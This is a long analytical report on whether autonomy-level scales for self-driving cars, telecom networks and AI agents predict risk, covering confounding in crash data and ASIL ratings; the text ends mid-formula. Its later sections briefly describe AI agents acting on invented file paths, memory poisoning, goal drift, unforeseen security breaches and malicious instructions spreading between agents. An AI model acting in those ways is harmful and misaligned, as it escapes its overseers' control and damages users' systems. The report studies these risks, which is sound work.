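# Whether autonomy levels track risk in driving, telecom networks and AI agents

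## Three numbered scales and how a system gets its level

An autonomy level is a number on a published scale for how much of a task a system does without a person. Engineers in the car industry have used such levels since 2014, and telecom operators since 2019. More recently, researchers have proposed several scales for AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. These scales started as shared vocabulary, but readers can also take a level as a sign of how dangerous a system is. This report examines whether levels help people predict risk, which here means how often harm occurs per unit of use, combined with how bad it is.

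Some airports run driverless shuttles on fixed paths, with physical barriers to keep everyone else out. The best-known scale comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places such shuttles at Level 4. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović, 2026) also places Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4, though they share city streets with cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers. Most people would expect the taxis to have far more chances to hurt someone, but both ratings are correct because the level describes who does the driving, and the machine does all of it in both vehicles.

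Scales of this kind go back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. They listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10, the computer does everything and controls whether the person is told afterwards. Later scales covered other tasks and used fewer levels, but they still sort systems by who does what.

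### Driving: SAE Levels 0 to 5

SAE first issued its standard, J3016, in January 2014. SAE took most of the structure from levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added a top level for full automation. The six levels are 0 (no driving automation), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial), 3 (conditional), 4 (high) and 5 (full).

The SAE scale divides up the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other road users. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time, so a robotaxi whose fleet software picks the next passenger ranks no higher than one whose passenger types in an address.

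A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is the usual example. A Level 2 feature handles steering and speed at once. At either level the system recognizes only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to keep watching and step in immediately when necessary. From Level 3 upward the system does all the watching and responding while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system, or ADS.

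Level 3 and Level 4 differ in the fallback, meaning what happens and who must act when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must stay ready to answer a request to intervene. In SAE International's example, a traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash scene, issues a request and continues driving for at least several seconds. The person then takes over and steers around the wreck. At Level 4, the ADS must handle the fallback itself by bringing the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. In SAE's example, a driverless vehicle in a city center has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

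Some Level 3 features can also stop safely on their own in certain conditions, such as when there is an empty shoulder beside the road. They are still not Level 4, because a Level 4 feature must manage the stop whenever one is needed. The definition is much less strict about what kind of stop is acceptable. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, a minimal risk condition can be reached by stopping in the current lane or driving back to the depot.

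A driving feature's level also depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed it for, such as types of road, speeds, weather, light and geographic area. At Levels 1 to 4, the ODD is limited. A Level 5 system has to handle any road and any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage in its region of the world.

SAE treats the division of work and the conditions of work as two separate axes, and acknowledges that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. A higher level is therefore not always harder to reach. SAE points out that Level 4 on an enclosed course is technically easier to achieve than Level 3 on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather. It considers a description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurate only if it includes the conditions, or ODD, along with the level. The airport shuttle and the taxi are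 both Level 4, and only the ODD distinguishes them.

With these terms in place, five questions sort any feature:

1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all of the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, it is Level 3.
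5. Does it work only within a limited ODD? If so, it is Level 4. If it has no such limit, it is Level 5.

The word "sustained" excludes a good deal of safety equipment. Automatic emergency braking and systems that nudge a drifting car back into its lane act only for a moment, so they do not count toward the level. A car with excellent emergency braking and a car with none both drive at Level 0 when no other feature is switched on.

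A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. SAE describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner can also drive it at Level 0, so one trip could involve all five levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) applies the same rule to heavy vehicles. Anyone counting crashes therefore needs a record of which feature was on, because the model name and list of installed options don't show this.

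The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's SAE level. In SAE's view, no set of tests could conclusively establish the level, so the level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and implies no judgment of how well it performs. A Level 3 feature is still Level 3 if the person behind the wheel falls asleep. A prototype is still Level 4 if the manufacturer intends the finished product to be Level 4, even if a test driver supervises it constantly and grabs the wheel when it errs. A mature commercial service can therefore have the same level as an unfinished system that needs a human to correct its errors.

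SAE last revised the standard in April 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the revision clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. If a vehicle such as a robotaxi sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, SAE counts it as Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat. Standards sellers still list the April 2021 text as the latest edition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the British standards catalogue marks as current and under review. Work on a new ISO/SAE version began in August 2023.

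### Telecom networks: Levels 0 to 5

Telecom operators rate the planning, building, repairing and tuning of a network on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association of operators and suppliers. *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced its six levels and borrowed openly from the car industry. The upper levels have the same names (partial, conditional, high, full), and one stated aim is to clarify people's role in the "dynamic network operations task", a phrase modeled on SAE's.

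Boasman-Patel and colleagues divide the work into five parts. Execution is carrying out a change, awareness is collecting data about the state of the network, analysis is finding out what is wrong and what might fix it, and decision is choosing a fix. Intent is the goal the other parts serve, such as a target for service quality in a given area. For every level, a grid assigns each part to personnel, to systems, or to both. As the level rises, systems take over execution first, then awareness, then analysis and decision together, and finally intent. Levels 1 to 4 need to hold only in selected scenarios, a restriction roughly like the ODD for cars, while Level 5 must hold in all scenarios.

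The body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, 3GPP, has its own version in a specification called TS 28.100. The European standards institute ETSI publishes it as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024). It uses the same five parts and the following assignment:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
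| 0 Manual | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 Assisted | Human & System | Human & System | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 Preliminary | System | Human & System | Human & System | Human | Human |
| 3 Intermediate | System | System | Human & System | Human & System | Human |
| 4 Advanced | System | System | System | System | Human & System |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

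The two grids differ slightly at Levels 1 and 2. In TM Forum's 2019 version, people handle awareness at Level 1 and analysis at Level 2, whereas in 3GPP's the system shares in those tasks at the same levels. A network whose engineers still did all the analysis could therefore reach Level 2 on TM Forum's grid but only Level 1 on 3GPP's.

"Human & System" is also a broad label. 3GPP leaves the pattern of cooperation to each scenario, so the label could cover both an engineer who checks every proposed change and one who wrote a set of rules last year and has not checked a change since. At all levels, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides a conflicting one that the system generated, but this safeguard protects the network only if someone reviews decisions.

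Network optimization, the routine tuning of a network for better performance, shows what changes at the upper levels. 3GPP splits this workflow into ten tasks. At Level 3, engineers turn a target for a district into control information, meaning rules about what counts as a problem, how to analyze it and how to adjust the network. The system collects the data and, if phones in the district keep losing signal, identifies the problem and classifies it as weak coverage. Using the engineers' rules, it then looks for the root cause, generates possible adjustments, selects one and applies it, for instance by changing the tilt of an antenna. It also predicts where performance will deteriorate next. Engineers then judge whether the network has met the target.

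At Level 4, engineers supply only the target and the rules for translating targets into control information and evaluating the result. The system does the translation and evaluation, and no longer depends on human rules to find the root cause, predict deterioration, or generate and choose adjustments. At Level 5, the system runs the entire workflow in every scenario without human intervention.

The largest change in day-to-day control therefore comes at Level 3, earlier than the names of the levels suggest. The system can already detect a problem and repair it at that level, and no step in 3GPP's description requires a person to approve the individual change. At Level 4, human judgment moves one stage earlier, from writing limits to setting the target. That may matter for harm, because a bad adjustment at Level 3 stays within limits that engineers wrote, whereas a mistranslated target at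 Level 4 could produce the wrong limits for everything that follows. Neither level's definition measures how serious such an error would be.

A telecom level also has to be tied to what was assessed. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* describes how assessors begin by choosing a scenario that combines one type of operation with one part of the network. Its example is fault management on the radio access network, the masts and radios that phones connect to. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* sets out the formal procedure, which produces a level for a network or part of one. An operator that announces "Level 4" may mean a single scenario or a rating that combines many task scores.

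Operators largely rate themselves. Some had already run internal evaluations when TM Forum's *IG1392 Autonomous Networks Levels Evaluation Whitepaper v1.0.0* called for a more standardized process and tools for comparing operators with their peers. TM Forum has since built such a tool, which Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes as a way for operators to assess and benchmark themselves. In a survey cited in TM Forum's *GB1059 Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) v1.0.0*, about half of the responding operators placed their companies at Level 1, while nearly 60% expected to reach at least Level 3 within three years. An operator that has promised its investors Level 4 has an incentive to rate itself highly.

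In the telecom literature, Boasman-Patel and colleagues do connect levels with outcomes. Separately from the grid that defines the levels, they published a table of use cases in which the expected repair time falls with each level. Services take weeks to fix at Level 0, days at Level 1, hours at Level 2, minutes at Level 3 and seconds at Level 4, and at Level 5 they never fail. These expectations come from a white paper written to promote automation, which gives no outage data for them. They can still be tested by checking whether operators at higher levels have shorter outages, and SAE offers no comparable prediction.

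### AI agents: several competing scales

No single autonomy scale has become standard for AI agents, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an agent either. They note that OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes the language model directing its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness", along with properties such as learning and goal-directed behavior.

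*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes the scale closest to the driving levels. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names its five levels after the user's role in each: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user may be a person or another AI agent. To isolate the effect of the level, the paper describes a hypothetical agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same throughout, as does the request it receives, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

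At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries, summarizes reports on demand and completes lines of code. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan that the user can edit directly, the two split the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works for long stretches, coming back for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take direct control. At Level 4, the user is an approver who signs off on what the agent submits, and at Level 5, the user is an observer who watches.

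Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. A program that runs unattended but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. It probably could not do much damage, whereas an agent with many tools could do a lot, even at a lower level of autonomy.

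They bring up harm at one point, when they advise that Level 1 agents are well suited to high-stakes work, where an inaccurate autonomous action would be especially harmful. If developers follow that advice, the highest-stakes tasks will be concentrated at the lowest level. Simply comparing how bad accidents are at each level could then make low autonomy look more dangerous than it is.

The developer sets the level in this scheme by deciding how the user can intervene. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. This would go further than J3016, under which the manufacturer's design intent determines the level.

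Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, look at the program instead of the user. Their five levels, adapted from an earlier proposal, depend on how much of the program's flow the model controls:

- In a simple processor, the model produces text and has no influence on what the program does next.
- In a router, the model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote.
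- At the tool-call level, the model chooses a function and the values to run it with.
- In a multi-step agent, the model also controls whether the program goes on to another step.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues note who is in control at each level. For a multi-step agent, people determine which functions exist, and the system determines which of them to run, when and how. At the top level, only the system is in control. It is unclear exactly where that level begins. Going by the table alone, any coding assistant that writes and runs a short script has reached it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe fully autonomous agents more narrowly, as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". An assistant confined to a sealed test environment might meet the table's definition but not the narrower one.

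The two agent scales can also disagree about a single system. An agent that writes and runs its own code but has to ask its user before every action belongs near the top of the scale that Mitchell and colleagues propose and near the bottom of the one from Feng and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues would put a script that sorts invoices overnight, with a model choosing one of two folders for each and nobody watching, one step above the bottom, as a router. The same script would be high on Feng and colleagues' scale because no user is involved. An incident report that described a system as a "Level 4 agent" would be close to useless unless it named the scale.

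Two other proposals avoid relying on one number. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), rate an AI system's capability separately from its autonomy. Their autonomy scale has six steps: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. They list examples of the risks that each step introduces. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the grades into a profile. Efficacy is how strongly an agent can affect its environment, so two agents with equally little supervision get different profiles if one can affect its environment much more than the other.

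### The scales compared

Each field assigns levels to something different. A level describes a feature in use for cars, a scenario or a whole network for telecom, and either the arrangement between agent and user or the structure of a program for AI agents. On the two scales used in industry, whoever sells or runs the system usually assigns its level. The definitions barely mention harm. The closest J3016 comes is the minimal risk condition, whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash, and even there SAE sets no maximum rate of crashes or injuries.

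| Scale | What it measures | What it rates | Who assigns the number | Does harm appear in the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International, Levels 0–5 | Who steers, watches the road and performs the fallback, and whether an ODD limits the feature | A driving feature while engaged | The manufacturer, from its design intent | Only as the purpose of the safe stop at Levels 4 and 5 |
| TM Forum, Levels 0–5 (Boasman-Patel and colleagues) | Which of five kinds of operations work people or systems do | A network or part of one, usually by scenario | Mostly the operator, by self-assessment | No; a separate table of use cases links levels to repair times |
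| 3GPP TS 28.100, Levels 0–5 (ETSI) | Whether a human, a system or both do each task | A workflow, a part of the network, or the whole | Whoever carries out the evaluation | No |
| Feng and colleagues, Levels 1–5 | The role left to the user | An agent as its developer designed it | The developer; an outside certifier under their proposal | No; stakes appear only in advice on choosing a level |
| Mitchell and colleagues, five levels | How much of the program's flow the model controls | A software system built around a model | Anyone who can inspect the program | No; the paper argues separately that risk rises with the level |
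| Morris and colleagues, autonomy Levels 0–5 | The role of the AI in the work | A way of using an AI system | The researcher or developer who applies the scale | Example risks accompany the steps but do not determine them |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, graded profile | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | An agent | The analyst who draws up the profile | Not directly; efficacy covers the agent's power to affect its environment |

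## What it would mean for a level to track risk

Official definitions of risk also combine the probability or frequency of harm with its severity. IEC's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, uses probability, while ERA's *Risk* (2018), a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency, uses frequency. Frequency is easier to work with here because crash and outage records are counts of past events.

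The frequency of incidents has to be measured against exposure, the amount of use during which they occurred, such as miles driven, user-hours of network service, or tool calls (single actions that an AI agent takes through a tool). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that covers more miles or serves more users has more chances to fail. A raw count of incidents therefore reflects both how well a system works and how much people use it. Units of exposure also differ between fields, and nobody can convert crashes per million miles into failures per million tool calls, so any test of the levels has to compare systems within one field.

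The statement that levels track risk can mean at least four things:

1. Systems at higher levels have more incidents per unit of exposure.
2. Systems at higher levels have worse incidents when they do have one.
3. The order of the levels holds across settings, so that if Level 3 is riskier than Level 2 on freeways, it is also riskier on city streets.
4. Systems at the same level are alike enough for the number to be informative about any one of them.

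Levels could still be useful if risk fell as they rose. An insurer could set prices by level whether crashes became steadily rarer or steadily more common from Level 2 to Level 4, as long as it knew which. Levels stop being useful if their order by risk changes from one setting to the next, or if systems at the same level differ too much in risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average Level 2 system has four serious crashes per 100 million miles and the average Level 4 system has five. If every system is close to the average for its level, the level predicts risk well. If the systems at each level range from one crash to twenty, knowing a system's level barely improves a guess about its risk. Statisticians measure this by dividing the variance between the level averages by the total variance among systems. A result near 1 means the level almost determines the risk, and a result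 near 0 means it hardly matters. Level 4 includes both the airport shuttle and the city robotaxi, which is a reason to expect a good deal of variation within a level.

### Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions

The next example is also invented. System A has more incidents than System B, but a smaller share of them are serious.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million miles | 10 | 2 |
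| Share of incidents that are serious | 1% | 10% |
| Serious incidents per million miles | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Minor incidents per million miles | 9.9 | 1.8 |

System A could have five times as many incidents as system B, while B has twice as many serious ones. If B has the higher autonomy level, it would be accurate to report either that the higher level has fewer incidents overall or that it has a larger number of serious ones.

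Which system is riskier overall depends on how much worse a serious incident is than a minor one, a judgment that crash records can't settle. If one serious incident counts as much as *w* minor ones, A's total harm per million miles is 9.9 + 0.1*w* and B's is 1.8 + 0.2*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 81, so B is riskier only if a serious injury is more than 81 times as bad as a dented bumper.

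Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the tables many organizations use to turn a frequency category and a severity category into a priority can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, these tables can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance would. An autonomy level carries even less information about risk, because its definition includes neither frequency nor severity.

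Differences in frequency also show up much sooner than differences in severity. After 10 million miles each, A would have about 100 incidents and B about 20, a clear difference. A would have about one serious incident and B about two, but chance could easily reverse that order. At 100 million miles each, the expected numbers of serious incidents would be 10 and 20, and the difference would start to be distinguishable from chance. Early evidence about a new level will therefore mostly concern minor incidents, which in this example make B look safer even though it has more serious incidents.

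### What spoils a simple comparison

Even with the right denominator, two levels can have different incident rates for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a third factor differs between the levels and also affects the incident rate.

For example, drivers mostly use Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021. According to Tesla's figures, its cars crashed 43% less often per mile with Autopilot on than with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. However, 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with about 30% of the other miles. A separate study of human drivers found about 2.01 times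 as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

From these figures, we can estimate how much of the gap comes from the roads. If the crash rate on freeways is 1, the rate elsewhere is 2.01. A car with Autopilot's mix of roads would average 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01, or about 1.07. A car with the other mix would average 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01, or about 1.71. Autopilot's rate would therefore be about 37% lower even if both cars were equally safe on any given road. After adjusting for road type, Goodall found that Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. The adjusted figure is rough, because the mileage split came from a study of only 28 vehicles and the calculation assumes that the ratio for human drivers also applies to Autopilot.

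Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem by matching road types from the start. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, so that a robotaxi's record on each can be compared with the human rate there.

Following the advice from Feng and colleagues to keep high-stakes work for Level 1 agents would create the same difficulty with tasks. In telecom, an operator might automate its newest equipment first, and the lower failure rate of new equipment would then look like a benefit of the higher level.

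Users differ too. Goodall estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11%, which suggests that the owners were at ages when people crash less. Drivers also choose when to switch a feature on. If they turn it off in heavy rain, those harder miles count as manual driving.

Reporting duties cause a different kind of error by affecting which incidents are recorded. US companies that run automated driving systems must report many crashes too minor for a police report, while most data on human drivers come from the police. Goodall cites estimates that people never report 15% of injury crashes and 24% of crashes with only property damage, and that police leave another 9% and 24%, respectively, out of their databases. Comparing the two sets of records directly would make automated vehicles look worse than they are.

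*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures several of these distortions in 828 crashes of automated driving systems from 2021 to 2024. Only 29% involved an evident injury, a tow or an airbag. Even treating a tow as a sign of a serious crash overstates the severity of robotaxi crashes, because fleet operators send a tow truck whenever a vehicle can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the larger set of 2,450 crashes up to 2026, companies reported 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

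Empty vehicles shift the numbers the other way, by lowering the injury rate for driverless vehicles. About half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's data had nobody inside when they crashed. In the crashes that Jang compared for severity, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless vehicles with passengers, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Whether to adjust for this depends on whether the question is about harm or driving ability, since an empty robotaxi puts fewer people at risk without necessarily driving better.

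Some levels also contain very few systems. Waymo was involved in 455 of the 456 crashes that companies reported as having no driver or operator at all. The share is that high partly because Cruise, another robotaxi company, listed a remote operator for its driverless crashes. When Jang included those, Waymo still accounted for 79% of the total. Comparing driverless cars with Level 2 cars therefore largely means comparing Waymo with Level 2 cars, and the results might not hold for the next company to reach Level 4.

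When there are few systems, they also drive few miles in total, and serious harm is rare. Lin and colleagues note that proving a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Goodall cites a calculation that a fleet of 100 vehicles would have to drive nonstop for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of fatal crashes matches the national average.

### ASIL, a number built from risk

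Carmakers also use a rating that starts from harm, as some scales in aviation and medicine do. ISO 26262 is an international standard for preventing harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. An ASIL applies to a particular malfunction of a particular system, such as lane centering that suddenly stops working.

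Engineers work out the ASIL from three estimates:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and is the chance of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. This differs from exposure in the sense of miles or hours of use. Driving fast on a divided highway gets E4 because it takes up more than 10% of operating time.
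- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. C3 means that doing so is difficult or impossible.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) combines the three numbers by simply adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any category, gives "quality management" (QM), meaning ordinary engineering practice is enough.

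Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied this method to a generic lane-centering system for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They repeated the ratings for automation Levels 1 to 5, which makes it possible to see what the level contributes. In one scenario, lane centering cuts out unexpectedly on a divided highway, and the car drifts off the road and hits a fixed object. The ratings come out as follows:

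| | High speed | Low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, driver steering within moments | E4 + S3 + C1 = 8, ASIL B | E4 + S1 + C1 = 6, QM |
| Level 4, no driver to rely on | E4 + S3 + C3 = 10, ASIL D | E4 + S1 + C3 = 8, ASIL B |

At high speed, removing the driver changes only controllability, from C1 to C3, which raises the rating from ASIL B to ASIL D. If the Level 4 vehicle drives slowly instead, only severity changes, from S3 to S1, and the rating returns to B. In this scenario, a slow vehicle with no driver needs the same ASIL as a fast one with an attentive driver.

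Low speed reduces the rated risk only if there are no pedestrians to hit. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) list a Level 4 vehicle losing lane centering at low speed on a smaller divided highway. The rating is B without pedestrians, but with them severity returns to S3 and the rating to D. The airport shuttle behind its barriers and the taxi among pedestrians differ in much the same way, and here the rating reflects the difference.

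For each hazard, ISO 26262 requires engineers to keep the worst rating from any scenario. Becker and colleagues rated unexpected loss of lane centering ASIL B at Level 1 and ASIL D at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, they rated it B if the design keeps the driver engaged and D if it doesn't, so a single autonomy level covered two different safety requirements. They rated steering too sharply D at every level, including Level 1. Only hazards in C3, the hardest class to control, can be rated D, so even an attentive driver would struggle to correct this one.

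An ASIL is still not a forecast of crashes. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 26262 merges assessing risk with deciding how rigorous the safety work must be.

Under the hardware targets that Schildbach lists, a critical ASIL D component may fail at most 10 times per billion hours, and an ASIL B or C component at most 100 times. A hazard rated D may therefore cause fewer accidents than one rated B, because engineers worked harder to prevent it. The rating also depends on judgment. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a classification method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

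ISO 26262 also leaves out harm from a system that works exactly as designed. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard implicitly assumes that a perfect implementation of the design will be safe. A robotaxi can misjudge a cyclist without any component failing, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

Controllability is the hardest of the three estimates to apply without a driver. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for Levels 4 and 5, so they took the most cautious value, C3, as the general starting point. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 from Level 3 upward. But if every driverless vehicle gets the same value, one with a well-tested backup system scores no better on controllability than one without.

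In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose rating the vehicle's own fallback instead. Their classes run from T0, for a seamless switch to a backup, to T3, for no workable fallback. Engineers would have to support each class with test results for a stated type of failure and set of driving conditions. The results would include how quickly the vehicle reached a safe stop and how often it succeeded. Engineers would also compare the intended fallback with the one the tests support. A truck designed to pull onto the shoulder could be rated one class worse on a road where the shoulder is blocked, while its SAE level stayed the same.

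## The view that more autonomy means more risk

Many people who write about AI agents treat a high autonomy level as a warning sign in its own right. Feng and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its policy on dangerous capabilities, placed systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" in a category of "significantly higher risk". Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, make the most direct case for the view and conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their argument has four steps:

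1. At each higher level, people give up more control to the system.
2. People who keep control can notice an error and stop it before it does harm.
3. The language models inside today's agents make errors.
4. Risk to people therefore rises with the level.

Suppose an agent misreads a date while booking a flight. If it asks before paying, its user has a chance to spot the mistake. If it pays without asking, the user has a ticket for the wrong day. If it also cancels a hotel room and emails colleagues about the new plan, someone has to trace several problems back to the misread date.

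Mitchell and colleagues give a higher-stakes example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. The alarm ended because people compared different warning systems and found that the readings did not match. A fully automatic response would not have included this check.

The expected harm per action is *e* × (1 − *c*) × *s*, where *e* is the chance that an action contains an error, *c* is the share of errors that a person catches, and *s* is the average harm from an uncaught error. If one action in 100 contains an error and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, one action in 1,000 does harm. Without the reviewer, one in 100 does. Risk therefore rises with the autonomy level as long as *c* falls and *e* and *s* stay the same.

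Autonomy may also increase *s*. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, point out that a language model's false statements can do more than misinform people once the model can act on them. An agent that invents a file path might run a command to delete what it finds there. If the agent stores the invented path in memory, it may act on it again weeks later.

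### What the evidence consists of

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and judged how each would change as autonomy increased. They did not calculate how often incidents happen at any level. They found three patterns, and some values fit more than one:

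- Inherent risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level. A language model can state something false whether it is answering one question or running a whole workflow.
- Amplified risks grow with the level. Privacy, safety and security all belong here. For security, the biggest change comes at the top level, because developers control the code at the first four levels and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open a breach they never foresaw.
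- Countervailing relationships bring both benefits and risks. An accurate agent saves more time as it takes on more tasks, while an inaccurate one leaves more errors for people to find and fix.

This review gives good reasons to expect some harms to grow with autonomy, but it can't show how fast or whether they outweigh the harms that autonomy prevents. An appendix rates each value at all five levels, and its colors show the balance of benefits and risks, "not absolute risk levels". A company could not use these ratings to estimate how many more incidents to expect after moving an agent up a level.

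Earlier work behind the view has the same limit. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan (2023) identified four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: loosely specified instructions, direct effects on the world, pursuit of goals, and long-term planning. Later writers cite the paper as showing that harm becomes more likely and more severe as agency increases, but Chan describes its purpose as anticipating harms.

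In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) offer 12 arguments for human oversight, ranging from job losses to threats to human existence. In one, they cite OECD figures, based on news reports, in which AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed past 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had launched shortly before, and far more people had begun using AI. The counts are not adjusted for use or broken down by autonomy level, and some of the increase may reflect journalists paying more attention.

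Su and colleagues come closest to tying particular dangers to particular levels. Their scale runs from simple tools at Level 1 to fully autonomous agents at Level 5, and they list the abilities that bring new weaknesses:

| New ability | Level where it first appears | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 3 | An attacker plants false information that the agent acts on later |
| Planning over many steps | 3 | A small flaw in the goal grows into a large failure |
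| Use of outside tools | 3 | The agent misuses a tool or does something irreversible |
| Revising its own strategy | 4 | The agent's goals drift away from what people intended |
| Coordination with other agents | 5 | Errors and malicious instructions spread from agent to agent |

They also compare older AI, language models on their own, and agents at eight points where an attacker or a fault could get in. They rate agents as high risk at all eight points and older AI as medium at most. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, supported by citations, not measured rates of successful attack.

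The bigger problem is that this scale combines autonomy with ability, which Feng and colleagues keep separate. An agent with memory and a dozen tools that had to ask permission before every step would have most of the Level 3 weaknesses in the table but rank low on Feng and colleagues' scale. The survey therefore supports the claim that more capable agents have more ways to fail. It provides less evidence about what happens when people supervise the same agent less closely.

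Its mathematics points the same way. Su and colleagues model an agent as seeking the largest total reward while keeping each type of harm under a limit:

E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ

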